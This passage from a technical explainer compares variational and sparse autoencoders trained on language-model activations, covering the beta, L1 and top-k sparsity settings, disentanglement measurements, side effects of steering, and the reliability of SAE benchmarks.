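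Other researchers train VAEs on activations without trying to interpret the individual units. *Curveball Steering* (2026) trains several VAEs on activations from prompts about one concept, such as power-seeking, to model the geometry of those activations. The codes have far fewer dimensions than the activations, which suits this purpose because no unit has to represent a single feature.

### Beta, the L1 weight and k

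Beta, the L1 weight λ and the number k all trade reconstruction against sparsity, but each switches units off under a different condition. The table's conditions for beta and λ are exact for linear decoders with perpendicular columns (of length 1 for the SAE).

| Setting | A unit is off when | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta | The variance along its direction is at most beta · s² | Every input |
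| L1 weight λ | The feature's strength in this input is at most λ/2 | This input |
| k | At least k other units have larger values | This input |

The difference matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in one input out of 1,000 and is absent from the rest. Its variance is about 0.001, so with s² = 0.01, a linear VAE leaves it out at any beta above 0.1. An SAE with λ = 0.1 can represent it at a strength of 0.95 whenever it occurs. In practice, SAEs also miss rare features. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger an SAE had to be to include a feature for it.

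Like beta, λ depends on scale. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5 but note that this value is meaningful only with their normalisation of the activations. k doesn't depend on scale, but it assigns the same number of units to simple and complicated inputs. VAEase avoids a manual setting by learning the noise variance, though this still amounts to choosing a point on the trade-off.

None of these settings directly optimizes for meaningful units. Templeton and colleagues call their objective "only a proxy" for interpretability, and when they tried a different sparsity penalty, the proxy measures improved while the features became less interpretable. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations with known features and found that SAEs that reconstructed well didn't reliably have good units. One kind of SAE used interference between features to improve reconstruction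 without learning the true features.

### Whether SAE features separate concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied disentanglement scores to SAEs trained on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known.

The SAE's DCI disentanglement was high, meaning that most units helped to predict only one property. Its completeness was low because each property was spread over many units, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Rossi's beta-VAEs showed the opposite pattern at very high beta, where one or two units each carried several properties. Interpreting the SAE would therefore require finding all the units for a property, whereas the difficulty with such a beta-VAE would be working out which property had changed a unit.

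Highly disentangled units could still give imprecise control. Mueller and colleagues took the unit most correlated with each property value, such as positive sentiment, set it to five times its largest training value and measured the effect on all the properties. For one type of SAE on Pythia-70M, the intended effect was on average only 0.29 times the combined side effects, compared with 0.84 times for the best type. Each sum covers several other property values, so a single side effect could still be smaller than the intended effect. Such an extreme setting may also cause side effects that a smaller change would not.

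Linear classifiers trained with labels identified the properties much better than the SAEs, unless two properties almost always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods for people who already know which concepts they want to find. SAEs remain useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label.

SAE features, like beta-VAE units, depend on the training run. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts.

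The measures used to compare SAEs can also disagree. Baker and Li scored an ordinary SAE and one with a KL term on two common tests, which measure how selectively removing a few units changes a classifier's output. At an equal number of live units, the KL version scored higher on one test (0.10 against 0.02) and lower on the other (0.11 against 0.19). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked such tests on artificial data, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect "oracle" built from the true features. On the test where the KL version had scored higher, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle.
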